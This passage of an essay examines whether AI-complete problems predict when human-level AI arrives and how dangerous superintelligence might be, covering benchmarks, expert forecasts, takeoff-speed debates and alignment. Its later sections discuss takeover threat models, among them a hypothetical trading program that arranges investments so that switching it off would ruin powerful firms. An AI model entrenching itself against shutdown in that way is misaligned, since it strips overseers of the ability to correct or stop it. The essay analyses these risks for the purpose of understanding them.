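The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, as Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so pressing buttons at random earns very little. The games ARC Prize uses for official scores are private. People can solve every game, but when ARC Prize released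 the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about graphs, yet it scored only 7.8% on these games. If original mathematics were AI-complete, or even a good predictor of general ability, we would expect a system that could settle a famous conjecture to handle simple games.

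Sol's low score was partly due to the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares the official harness with one that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. In one game, Sol completed all six levels with the second harness, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official one. The change tripled Sol's score on the benchmark, but the score was still far below what people can achieve.

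Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. On a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9% and cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

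Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those figures come from different harnesses (the software around the model), and that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is right for comparing models, but the higher figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players don't have to forget their reasoning between moves. The gap between Astra's two scores also shows that what a system can do depends on its harness.

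Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, but Epoch's index showed no comparable leap in general ability. Epoch gave Astra a score of 167, about what the index's existing trend would have suggested. Both results are possible because, in Epoch's formula, a model's expected score on a test with a steep slope can jump from almost nothing to almost full marks while its capability rises steadily. Anyone who had chosen ARC-AGI-3 as the decisive problem would therefore have seen almost no progress in the spring and a breakthrough in September, while Epoch's broader set of tests showed steady improvement.

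ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This caution is reasonable even though the test was designed to resist narrow solutions and Astra is a general-purpose system. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar games, and you can't tell from the score how much of this training it had. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win. Astra's results in the games and in mathematics are together much better evidence of general ability than either would be alone. But they are little help in judging whether Astra could learn a job over several months, where the rules change and there is no clear signal of success.

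## What does AI-completeness imply about when human-level AI arrives?

If translation, vision and common sense are each equivalent to general intelligence, nobody will fully solve any of them before machines reach human level, and a machine at human level will solve all three. We would therefore expect a long period with none of them solved, then a short one in which they all are. If the problems aren't equivalent, we would expect people to solve them one at a time over years or decades, as they found methods that worked.

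AI-completeness implies only that AI-complete problems will be solved together, not that human-level AI will arrive abruptly and with little warning. If, for example, machines translate 60% of difficult sentences correctly in one year, 75% two years later and 90% two years after that, they are steadily approaching the 95% that a competent person manages. If their scores for vision and common sense rise in step, machines will reach human level on all three at once, and anyone who plotted the scores could see it coming. Human-level AI would arrive without warning only if performance stayed poor until some missing ingredient was in place, which is a further assumption.

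The forecast also depends on the meaning of "equivalent". If solving one AI-complete problem presupposes solving the others, all the solutions arrive at the same time. If a solution transfers, the others may be delayed while somebody writes the conversion software. If only the method transfers, the delay may be longer, perhaps many years if the next problem has no good training data. If abilities are only correlated, the dates should cluster, but some could be far from the rest. On any of these readings, people could solve problems that aren't AI-complete at any time, so a steady run of such successes counts against the forecast only if somebody had called those problems AI-complete.

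Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, examined whether AI progress in ordinary work comes as a crashing wave, in which AI suddenly becomes good at a narrow set of tasks, or a rising tide, in which it improves continuously at many. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of language models' performance on more than 6,000 tasks from a US Department of Labor list. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues found little evidence of crashing waves.

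This result doesn't fit either of the forecasts we started with, because the models improved at many tasks at the same time, but gradually. However, it covers only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, and those are the tasks where performance is most likely to improve together.

### The debate about sudden progress

The best-known debate about sudden progress was mostly about arguments other than AI-completeness. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held it in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find a few deep insights into how to build a mind, and that its system could then pull far ahead of everyone else's. His main argument was that an AI could improve itself, but he also cited evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet only humans have built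 cities and rockets.

Hanson replied that useful ability comes mostly from many tools and pieces of knowledge that each help a little. Companies can buy or copy these from one another, so he expected AI to improve across the whole economy instead of in one laboratory. If Yudkowsky was right about the insights, systems would do badly at many tasks until they had those insights, and then might become good at all those tasks at once. Someone who believes in AI-completeness expects something similar, although this could happen without any single task being equivalent to the rest.

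Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a "slow" takeoff, though world output has recently taken more than 20 years to double. His main reason was that many people are trying to build useful AI, so somebody will probably build a system that has large effects before anyone builds a slightly better one that transforms the economy. He thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading because evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas engineers are trying to make each system useful.

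Christiano also doubted the premise of an argument that closely resembles equivalence, which is that every fact about the world is entangled with every other. If that were true, understanding might "click". A system that understood a fifth of the world would find nearly every sentence on the internet confusing, but once it understood enough, the rest would quickly make sense. He also thought a general system would understand each subject a little at first and then gradually better, rather than mastering some subjects while others remained a complete mystery.

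A system reaches human level across the whole range of tasks only when its weakest ability does. If ability in every subject rises smoothly, so does ability in whichever subject is weakest at the time. So even this demanding definition doesn't produce a jump unless at least one of the separate abilities jumps, though the rise could still be fast.

### Can we see partial progress?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", has suggested why we might get little warning before human-level AI arrives. In *Artificial General Intelligence: Concept, State of the Art, and Future Prospects* (2014), he describes "cognitive synergy", in which abilities such as memory, perception, language and planning help solve problems that one of them can't solve alone. On this view, a system with most of the necessary parts may perform much worse than we would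 expect from the number of parts.

For example, suppose a task requires ten abilities and fails if any one of them fails. If each ability works half the time, independently of the others, the system succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If each works 70% of the time, it succeeds in about 3% of attempts. At 90% it succeeds in 35%, and at 99% in 90%. Improving every ability from 50% to 70% would take a great deal of work but raise the system's success rate by less than three percentage points.

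Testing the parts separately is an unreliable way to measure progress, because a specialized program can often beat a general system at a test of one ability, and a part designed to rely on the others may do badly alone. So Goertzel's claim is plausible, but it also gives anyone whose project isn't working an excuse, because a low score could mean either that the system is one part short of human level or that the whole design is hopeless.

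In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel expected human-level AI within one to two decades, though he allowed that nobody could know exactly when. His forecast didn't depend on test scores. He wrote that science often advances step by step until a breakthrough changes a field's direction.

Hanson makes the opposite assumption about partial progress. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a later post in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's book, describes his informal survey asking researchers what fraction of the distance to human level their part of AI had covered in 20 years. Most said 10% or less. At 10% every 20 years, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years. By contrast, most surveys that asked for a year had median dates between about 2035 and 2050.

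If abilities depend on one another as Goertzel suggests, the fraction Hanson asked for has no clear meaning. The system whose ten parts each work 70% of the time has come about 3% of the way if progress is measured by its success at the whole task, but about 40% of the way if it is measured by how far the parts have improved from 50% towards the 99% they need. Neither figure shows how many years the rest will take.

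Language models give us some evidence about this, because their scores on broad collections of tests have risen fairly steadily. Partial progress has therefore been visible, at least for the abilities that people test. Goertzel could reply that the missing abilities are the ones we don't test well, such as learning over several months. That may be true, but most of the other abilities developed without them.

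### The sceptical use of unsolved problems

Sceptics use the argument in reverse, saying that human-level AI is far away because machines lack common sense. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a more careful version of this case in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She criticizes people who treat every narrow success as a first step along a continuous path to general intelligence, a mistake the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called the first-step fallacy. Mitchell says the unexpected obstacle on that path has always been common sense.

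An unsolved problem doesn't show how long the solution will take, so sceptics need a further reason to think that common sense is far off. They usually point out that people have tried for decades and failed. This is fair evidence, but it gets weaker once some attempts begin to work.

A sceptic who would count a machine's failure on a test as evidence that human-level AI is distant must also count a success as evidence that it is nearer. Suppose that in 2015 she gives a 30% chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2045, and a 50% chance that a machine will pass a certain test of common sense by 2025. If none passes, she plans to lower her estimate to 20%. Her present 30% has to be the average of her estimates for the two outcomes, so she is committed to raising it to 40% if a machine passes.

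She might still be a sceptic at 40%. If she learned that the machine had passed by a shortcut, she could reasonably return to about 30%, her estimate before the test. But if she says the test was always worthless, then failing it wouldn't have been evidence either, and she should never have planned to lower her estimate to 20%.

She could instead say that the test was good but the problem was not AI-complete after all. This is reasonable, and researchers said something similar about Winograd schemas. But then she can't go on using machines' old failures at that problem as evidence about general intelligence. If her estimate for 2045 is still low, it has to rest on something else, such as machines' unreliability over long projects. She should also say what result would change her mind about that, preferably before somebody gets it.

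### What experts expect

People who believe that a set of tasks is equivalent to human-level intelligence should expect AI to manage all of them at roughly the same time. As an early check on this, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel's *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011) surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence about when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, doing third-grade schoolwork, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level.

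The experts disagreed strongly about both when machines would reach each milestone and in what order. A machine might not progress as people do, from third-grade work to Nobel-quality science much later. Some experts thought it could do the science before passing the Turing test, because it doesn't need to imitate human quirks to make discoveries. This now looks like a good point, since machines have produced some original mathematics before passing a long, demanding Turing test.

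The reading-group post gives the survey's median dates for human-level AI as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. These dates may be too early because the survey covered only 21 people, all at a conference for those who take AGI seriously. The post compared other groups of forecasters and estimated that selecting respondents this way could shift a median by a few decades at most.

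AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run much larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving a truck by 2027, working in retail by 2031, writing a bestselling book by 2049, and working as a surgeon by 2053. They gave the same chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by about 2061.

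Shipman had suggested both translation and bestselling novels as AI-complete problems, yet the researchers' median forecasts for them were 25 years apart. This is partly because the questions set different standards. The machine translator only had to match someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, while few human writers ever produce a bestseller. Each respondent also gave dates for only some of the tasks, so the gap is partly due to differences between the groups who answered.

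The later surveys show the same spread. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecasts gave AI at least a 50% chance by 2028 of building a payment-processing website from scratch and of writing a song that could pass for a popular musician's. The 50% date for AI that could do every task was 2047, almost two decades later.

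AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the new forecast dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows the date by which respondents in each survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

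| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gaps between the two dates are strange. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether the researchers really expected us to have AI that was better than people at everything and then leave it unused for generations.

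*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the gap by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. This explanation doesn't fit the survey, because both questions asked respondents to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute.

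AI Impacts gave each respondent only one of the two questions, so the two sets of answers came from different people. The change of wording moved the answer by more than half a century, perhaps because "every task" made people think of exams and programming, while "every occupation" made them think of plumbers and nurses. We therefore can't treat the 25 years between translation and bestsellers as a precise measure of how researchers think those abilities are related. The surveys do show that researchers, as a group, don't expect hard tasks to be solved all at once.

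The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each respondent's pairs and then merge the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the task and occupation answers from 2023 and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The shift toward earlier dates is more informative. The date for every task was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 18 years away in the 2024 survey. Changes in the questions can't explain this, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes them as nearly identical from one survey to the next. But only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The respondents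 also answered before the 2026 results in games and mathematics.

A more general reason not to rely on anyone's date is that people develop good judgment mainly in fields with regular patterns and prompt feedback, according to the research on expertise reviewed in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but somebody who predicts human-level AI for 2042 may wait years to find out.

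A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked the same groups about both a particular ability and general intelligence. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. For AGI, defined as a machine that can do nearly all non-physical work at a high professional level, the median date was 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events, gave 2028 and 2047. Both groups therefore expected a gap of about 20 years, which would make little sense if they thought the programming ability was equivalent to general intelligence.

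Other forecasters expect a much shorter wait. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Their forecasts of that year's benchmark scores were about right, which is mildly encouraging, but accurately predicting test scores a year ahead doesn't show whether those tests cover everything people can do.

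### Four tests in one question

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and the site combines their predictions, has a question about when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly known. A single system has to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind required for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award that no program ever won for text conversation that judges couldn't tell from a person's;
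- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the standard controls.

If any one of these four tests were AI-complete, the other three would be unnecessary, because a system that passed it would already have human-level intelligence and could presumably manage a school exam and an old video game. By requiring a system to pass all four, Metaculus concedes that a narrow system might pass any one of them. Metaculus also requires the system to be unified enough to, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game. This is a further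 concession, since without that rule a developer could pass all four tests by connecting four specialized programs.

Forecasts for a bundle can also show how closely people think the tests are related. Suppose forecasters give each of the four tests an 80% chance of being passed by a certain date. If the tests are equivalent, the chance that all four are passed is also 80%. If they are unrelated, it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A forecast of 65% for all four would mean that forecasters expect success at one test to make success at the others more likely, but not certain.

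In late July 2026, the median date on Metaculus was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The rules may push this date later than one would expect from the listed tasks, which include Winograd schemas and school mathematics. Modern language models have almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams in their training data, so a strict judge could disqualify a system on those grounds even if it can do research mathematics. The forecast is therefore partly about whether anyone will choose to build and test a system that meets these conditions.

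Metaculus has a harder question that replaces these tests with exams in many subjects, difficult programming problems, assembling a detailed model car from its instructions, and a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine. The median forecast was October 2032, about four years later than for the easier question. The model car may account for much of the difference, because it requires a robot that can handle small parts.

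## What does AI-completeness imply about the danger of superintelligence?

The argument from AI-completeness stops at human-level intelligence. To turn it into a warning about superintelligence, someone has to add more steps:

1. System S has solved an AI-complete problem, so S is at or near human level.
2. A human-level system can do AI research.
3. Once AI systems do the research, they will soon produce a superintelligent one.
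4. A superintelligent system would be powerful enough to do enormous harm.
5. It might do that harm, because its goals might not be ours.

AI-completeness supports only step 1. Although AI researchers are human, step 2 is not true by definition, because a system that only matched a typical adult would be little use in an AI laboratory, at least until somebody trained it. AI-completeness has no bearing on steps 3 to 5.

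### From human level to superintelligence

In a 2009 essay, Bostrom wrote that we probably couldn't know whether human-level AI would take decades or centuries, but he called the step from there to superintelligence "likely to be much quicker". He reasoned that people have to make most of the improvements until machines reach human level. After that, a machine that was clever enough and easy to modify might design a smarter version of itself, which would design a smarter one still, with each round taking less time than the last. He added that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, and that a new copy of a program starts with everything the original had learned, whereas a new human researcher has to learn from birth.

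His book expresses this as an equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, another post in the LessWrong discussion, explains. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (the effort going into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). At a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system's own work begins to drive most of its improvement. He thought optimization power would then rise steeply while recalcitrance probably wouldn't, so the whole transition would most likely take between minutes and years.

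The post disputes the argument, mainly because a project can attract a lot of interest and money without getting close to crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, this saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives slightly sooner. Many technologies help to improve themselves in this way without runaway growth.

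Even a project that has passed crossover might slow down. Suppose AI systems do all the research at a laboratory and take 12 months to double their own research ability. After that, they do twice as much work per month. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the next will take 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress slows even though no humans are involved. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work, the next will take nine months and the one after that less than seven. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though the laboratory would presumably run out of chips or electricity first.

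Cunningham and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They point out that AI has long had feedback loops, as most technologies arguably have, but that "self-sustaining acceleration" would be new. In that case, AI systems would speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. In the example, fully automating AI research was enough to produce this only when the work didn't get harder too quickly, though some people have assumed that full automation would be enough by itself.

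*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models a race between feedback and growing difficulty. In its model, the point at which progress begins to amplify itself need not come at any particular level of ability. A system could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration, and progress could be rapid without passing it. If companies share their improvements, the field as a whole could pass it even if no single company had. This result is theoretical and doesn't establish where the real point is. But if the model is right, even a perfect test for human-level intelligence wouldn't show whether step 3 had begun.

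AI-completeness might have supported another of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a quick transition. He suggested that a human-level AI could rapidly read the whole internet and become much better as a result. A commenter on the post asked why the AI wouldn't have read most of it already, while it was still stupid. Another suggested that perhaps machines below human level can't read. If understanding text were AI-complete, that would be a good answer, because a machine would have to reach human level before it could learn from the internet's text. But language models went through much of the internet while they were still weak, so their developers have already used up a large part of the advantage Bostrom described.

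### Does one ability bring the others?

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Ernest Davis (2014), the computer scientist who composed most of the Winograd schemas, objected that the book treats intelligence as a quantity with a single value. He expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but wrote that the prediction of a quick transition depends heavily on it. Davis argued that we can measure a machine's speed and memory but don't know how they relate to intelligence, and that running faster only saves time. He also argued that more intelligence doesn't necessarily bring more power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence to a man among mice, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant among mice.

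The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, answered in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It said the argument doesn't need a single quantity and quoted a version by the philosopher David Chalmers that uses programming ability instead. In his version, if people can build systems that program better than people do, those systems can build even better programmers. If programming ability goes along with other kinds of reasoning, those will improve too.

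The second "if" applies the weakest correlation reading of AI-completeness to a machine that is rewriting itself. MIRI didn't take it for granted. It thought the issue depended on five questions, one of which was whether a cascade of improvements in programming would carry over to the abilities we care about more directly or leave them far behind. It also wrote that it saw no obvious reason to expect machines to have a general factor as informative as the one in people. That makes its case harder, because without such a factor a machine could become an excellent programmer and still be very bad at persuading people.

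MIRI had the stronger argument about speed. A scientist who thinks a million times faster than a person does about 115 years of thinking in an hour, and Bostrom was worried about exactly that kind of time saving. MIRI conceded that if a discovery needs a new particle accelerator, the time it takes to build the accelerator may limit how quickly the discovery is made. AI research has similar delays, since a fast thinker still has to wait for a long training run to finish.

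They also disagreed about computer vision, one of the Jargon File's two examples of an AI-complete problem. Bostrom had illustrated how hard it would be to give a computer ethics by pointing to the difficulty of programming one to see. Davis replied that vision is a central problem in AI, so anyone who assumes human-level AI already assumes that somebody will solve it. MIRI answered that you probably don't need to solve every AI problem to build a generally intelligent machine. A blind machine might be enough, and its owners could then have it work on vision.

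MIRI, one of the organizations most worried about superintelligence, didn't believe that the famous hard problems had to be solved together. It thought the important question was which breakthroughs are needed to automate the most useful kinds of computer science. A machine that could do that work might start the process in step 3 while it still couldn't see, in which case a list of unsolved AI-complete problems would not be reassuring.

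### Is AI research itself AI-complete?

If AI research is AI-complete, nobody can fully automate it before machines can do everything else that people do. We would then have a fairly obvious warning, because machines would be running shops and teaching French at about the time they took over AI research. If AI research isn't AI-complete, machines could take it over while they were still bad at many other jobs.

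The first view has some merit. An AI researcher has to choose a question, notice when a result is too good to be true, and decide when to give up on an idea after three months of work. These tasks take judgment that people once expected only a general intelligence to have. On the other hand, the work happens almost entirely on computers, a lot of it is programming, and many experiments end in a score that shows whether the new method beat the old one. Language models have improved fastest at this sort of work. In 2014, a commenter on the reading-group post similarly wrote that the first program to be good at improving algorithms needn't be able to cope with the real world.

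In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so we should treat this evidence with some caution.

The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If it were a share of working time, and machines did that share instantly while the rest took as long as before, the research would be about 35% faster. At 90%, it would be ten times as fast. These estimates leave out experiments that people would never have had time for, which may matter more. As long as some part of the work still needs people, that part limits the speed. The argument for a very fast transition therefore depends on whether machines can do the last and hardest tenth of the job, which is the part most likely to require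 general intelligence.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, directly tested the hard part, open-ended research. Most tests leave it out because they give AI agents narrow problems with checkable answers. Other researchers have submitted AI-written papers for peer review, but reviewers are overworked and their verdicts depend partly on luck. Kirgis and colleagues instead took two good unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave AI agents each paper's main question, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' original authors to grade the results.

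The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both papers. The team wrote in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that the rejections were unambiguous, and that it then spent over a hundred hours going through the agents' logs to find out why. One recurring problem was poor judgment.

Two papers are a small sample, and a grader who has already answered a question may be hard on somebody who approaches it differently. Few people could write a paper for a top conference in six days either. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as badly on one of the papers, but companies have released stronger models since. Still, the division between engineering and judgment is probably real, because an earlier experiment found something similar.

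*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an experiment in which six language-model agents, each assigned its own stage of the research process, tried to produce four machine-learning papers. Three attempts failed while the agents were carrying out the research or evaluating it. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at a conference that required an AI system as first author. The agents tended to fall back on whatever was common in their training data, drift from the plan when it became difficult, and lose track of earlier work.

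So far, the engineering in AI research looks like another task that machines can do without human-level intelligence. Choosing and judging ideas may require it, although people once thought choosing a move in Go did too. We can't tell from the evidence whether machines will learn this kind of judgment separately or only along with most other human abilities.

### Superhuman services without a general agent

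Most versions of the chain assume that there will eventually be a single machine with human-level intelligence and goals of its own. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks we may never need one. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a particular kind of task. One of these services would develop new ones.

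For example, a hospital might want a program to schedule its operations. It would describe the job to a development service, which would collect the data, train a scheduler, test it and hand it over. The scheduler might be better at scheduling than any human administrator and do nothing else. If the development service could do this for any task, the whole collection could do everything we expect from a general intelligence, and no part of it would need to be a general agent pursuing a goal in the world. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services".

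His example of a safe service that might become superintelligent is translation, which is also the standard example of an AI-complete problem. He accepts that a translator may need broad knowledge of the world, much as Bar-Hillel had argued, but holds that a system can have such knowledge and still stick to one task. If he is right, even a proof that good translation takes human-level understanding wouldn't show that a good translation system was dangerous, because the system might use its understanding of inheritance law or playpens only to translate.

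This argument allows for rapid progress. Drexler thinks automating AI research is the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, and that specialized tools can do it. He accepts step 3 of the chain without assuming a general agent.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued on economic grounds that customers will prefer an AI that can act for itself to one that only gives advice, because having a person read the advice and act on it is slow and expensive. An AI that acts for itself can also learn more, because it can choose what to try next. Drexler replies to this kind of objection that people want particular jobs done, and that an all-purpose agent adds nothing of value to a good set of services.

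Events since 2019 mostly support Gwern's view. Companies train one general-purpose model, connect it to tools and sell it as an agent. Even the specialist translator Algharb started from a general model. But Drexler's description is still fairly close in one respect. Customers mostly give these agents limited tasks, and a model that drafts a contract in one session usually has no project that continues into the next.

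Drexler also grants that a world of services would have many dangers. Services could help bad actors or make seductive and addictive products, and somebody could use them to build the kind of agent that worried Bostrom. He leaves to further research how to keep unintended agent-like behaviour from emerging in a large collection of services.

### Dangerous abilities one at a time

A single ability may be enough to make an AI system dangerous. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* imagined a trading program that arranges its investments so that stopping it would ruin many powerful firms, while letting it run makes them money. The program would need great skill in one important field and a way to discourage people from switching it off, but it wouldn't need to understand jokes or recognize a bottle. The example is a little far-fetched, because the program would have to know a good deal about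 people to predict how the firms would react, but it shows that being dangerous is different from being human-level at everything.

AI companies' safety rules are based on this difference. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate thresholds for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical weapons, and for AI's ability to improve itself. A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, for instance, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at that level, and said that only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities. OpenAI didn't first have to decide whether Astra had human-level intelligence. Astra is a general-purpose model, so it doesn't prove that a narrow system could be as good at hacking, but the same threshold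 would apply to one.

Astra's hacking abilities also make one of Davis's suggestions less convincing. He proposed that conventional programs whose behaviour people understand very well should run power grids and nuclear weapons, and that we should protect those programs from sabotage by AI. He wrote that we already have to protect them from human saboteurs, and that the problems are "not very different". That comparison was reasonable in 2014, but it is less reasonable if a model can search thousands of systems for flaws at once, day and night.

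A society that waited for a machine to solve an AI-complete problem before taking precautions might wait too long. It could also panic too early, because a system could pass one of Chow's tests by writing a great novel and still be unable to hurt anybody.

### Is alignment AI-complete?

Alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with what people intend or value, may also be AI-complete. If it is, nobody can fully solve it until somebody builds the kind of machine that alignment is meant to make safe.

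The philosopher Travis LaCroix comes close to saying so in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022). He compares an AI system to a mechanic or a chief executive, who acts for someone else and knows things that person doesn't. Most of the trouble in such relationships comes from missing information. A car owner who could see what the mechanic saw wouldn't pay for parts the car didn't need. LaCroix argues that when the task is complicated, only language can convey enough information between the two sides. People align their children's values with their own largely by talking to them, and we take this for granted because children learn to talk.

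LaCroix then adds Bostrom's passage about language. If understanding language is AI-complete, a machine that understands us well enough to be aligned will already be at or very near human level, and by then we may be unable to control it. That would make alignment AI-hard, because solving it would require solving an AI-complete problem first. LaCroix also notes that AI-completeness is only an informal idea, so Bostrom may be wrong, and there could be machines that understand language and remain under control.

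Language models have since made that escape look much more plausible. They follow long, complicated instructions, although they still can't do many of the things people can. LaCroix denied in 2022 that such models really had language, and one could still hold that view. But language matters to his argument as a way of telling a machine what we want, and in practice we can tell these models a great deal. He also claimed only that language is necessary for alignment, not that it is sufficient.

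Davis thought that understanding human morality was one of the easier problems in AI, and that a machine as good at manipulating people as Bostrom feared would have to understand their moral standards anyway. He suggested choosing some admirable dead people, letting the machine read their biographies, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They should be dead, he joked, because Bostrom would expect the machine to manipulate living ones. Davis couldn't see why it would be hard to get a machine that understood morality to comply with it.

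MIRI replied that a machine could understand our motives without acquiring them, just as we can understand a stranger's. A con artist, for example, can know what people want and still cheat them. So alignment includes at least two problems. The first is working out what people would want in any situation, which may well be AI-complete, since it takes common sense, language and some knowledge of almost everything people care about. The second is getting a machine to act on what it has worked out. This is a different kind of problem, because a machine can have all the necessary ability and not use it. If "alignment is AI-complete" is true, it is probably true of the first problem, which is the less worrying one.

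If the whole alignment problem is AI-complete, the natural plan would be to build a human-level machine and have it solve alignment for us, as MIRI's blind machine would solve vision. Progress would be harder to check than in vision, because we can see whether a program is getting better at recognizing cats, whereas people disagree about ethics and couldn't easily tell whether a machine was improving. MIRI adds that we would have to solve a good part of the problem before we could trust a machine's advice on how to make it trustworthy. How bad this is depends on step 3. People would have time to check the machines' advice and correct mistakes if machines stayed near human level for ten years, but not if they stayed there for a week.

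Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence. If he is right, fully controlling one is beyond human level and so can't be AI-complete, as Shipman said of McCarthy's logic problem. Yampolskiy also says that partial safety isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. On that view, Mallery's optimism about partial solutions wouldn't carry over to machines that can do irreversible damage.

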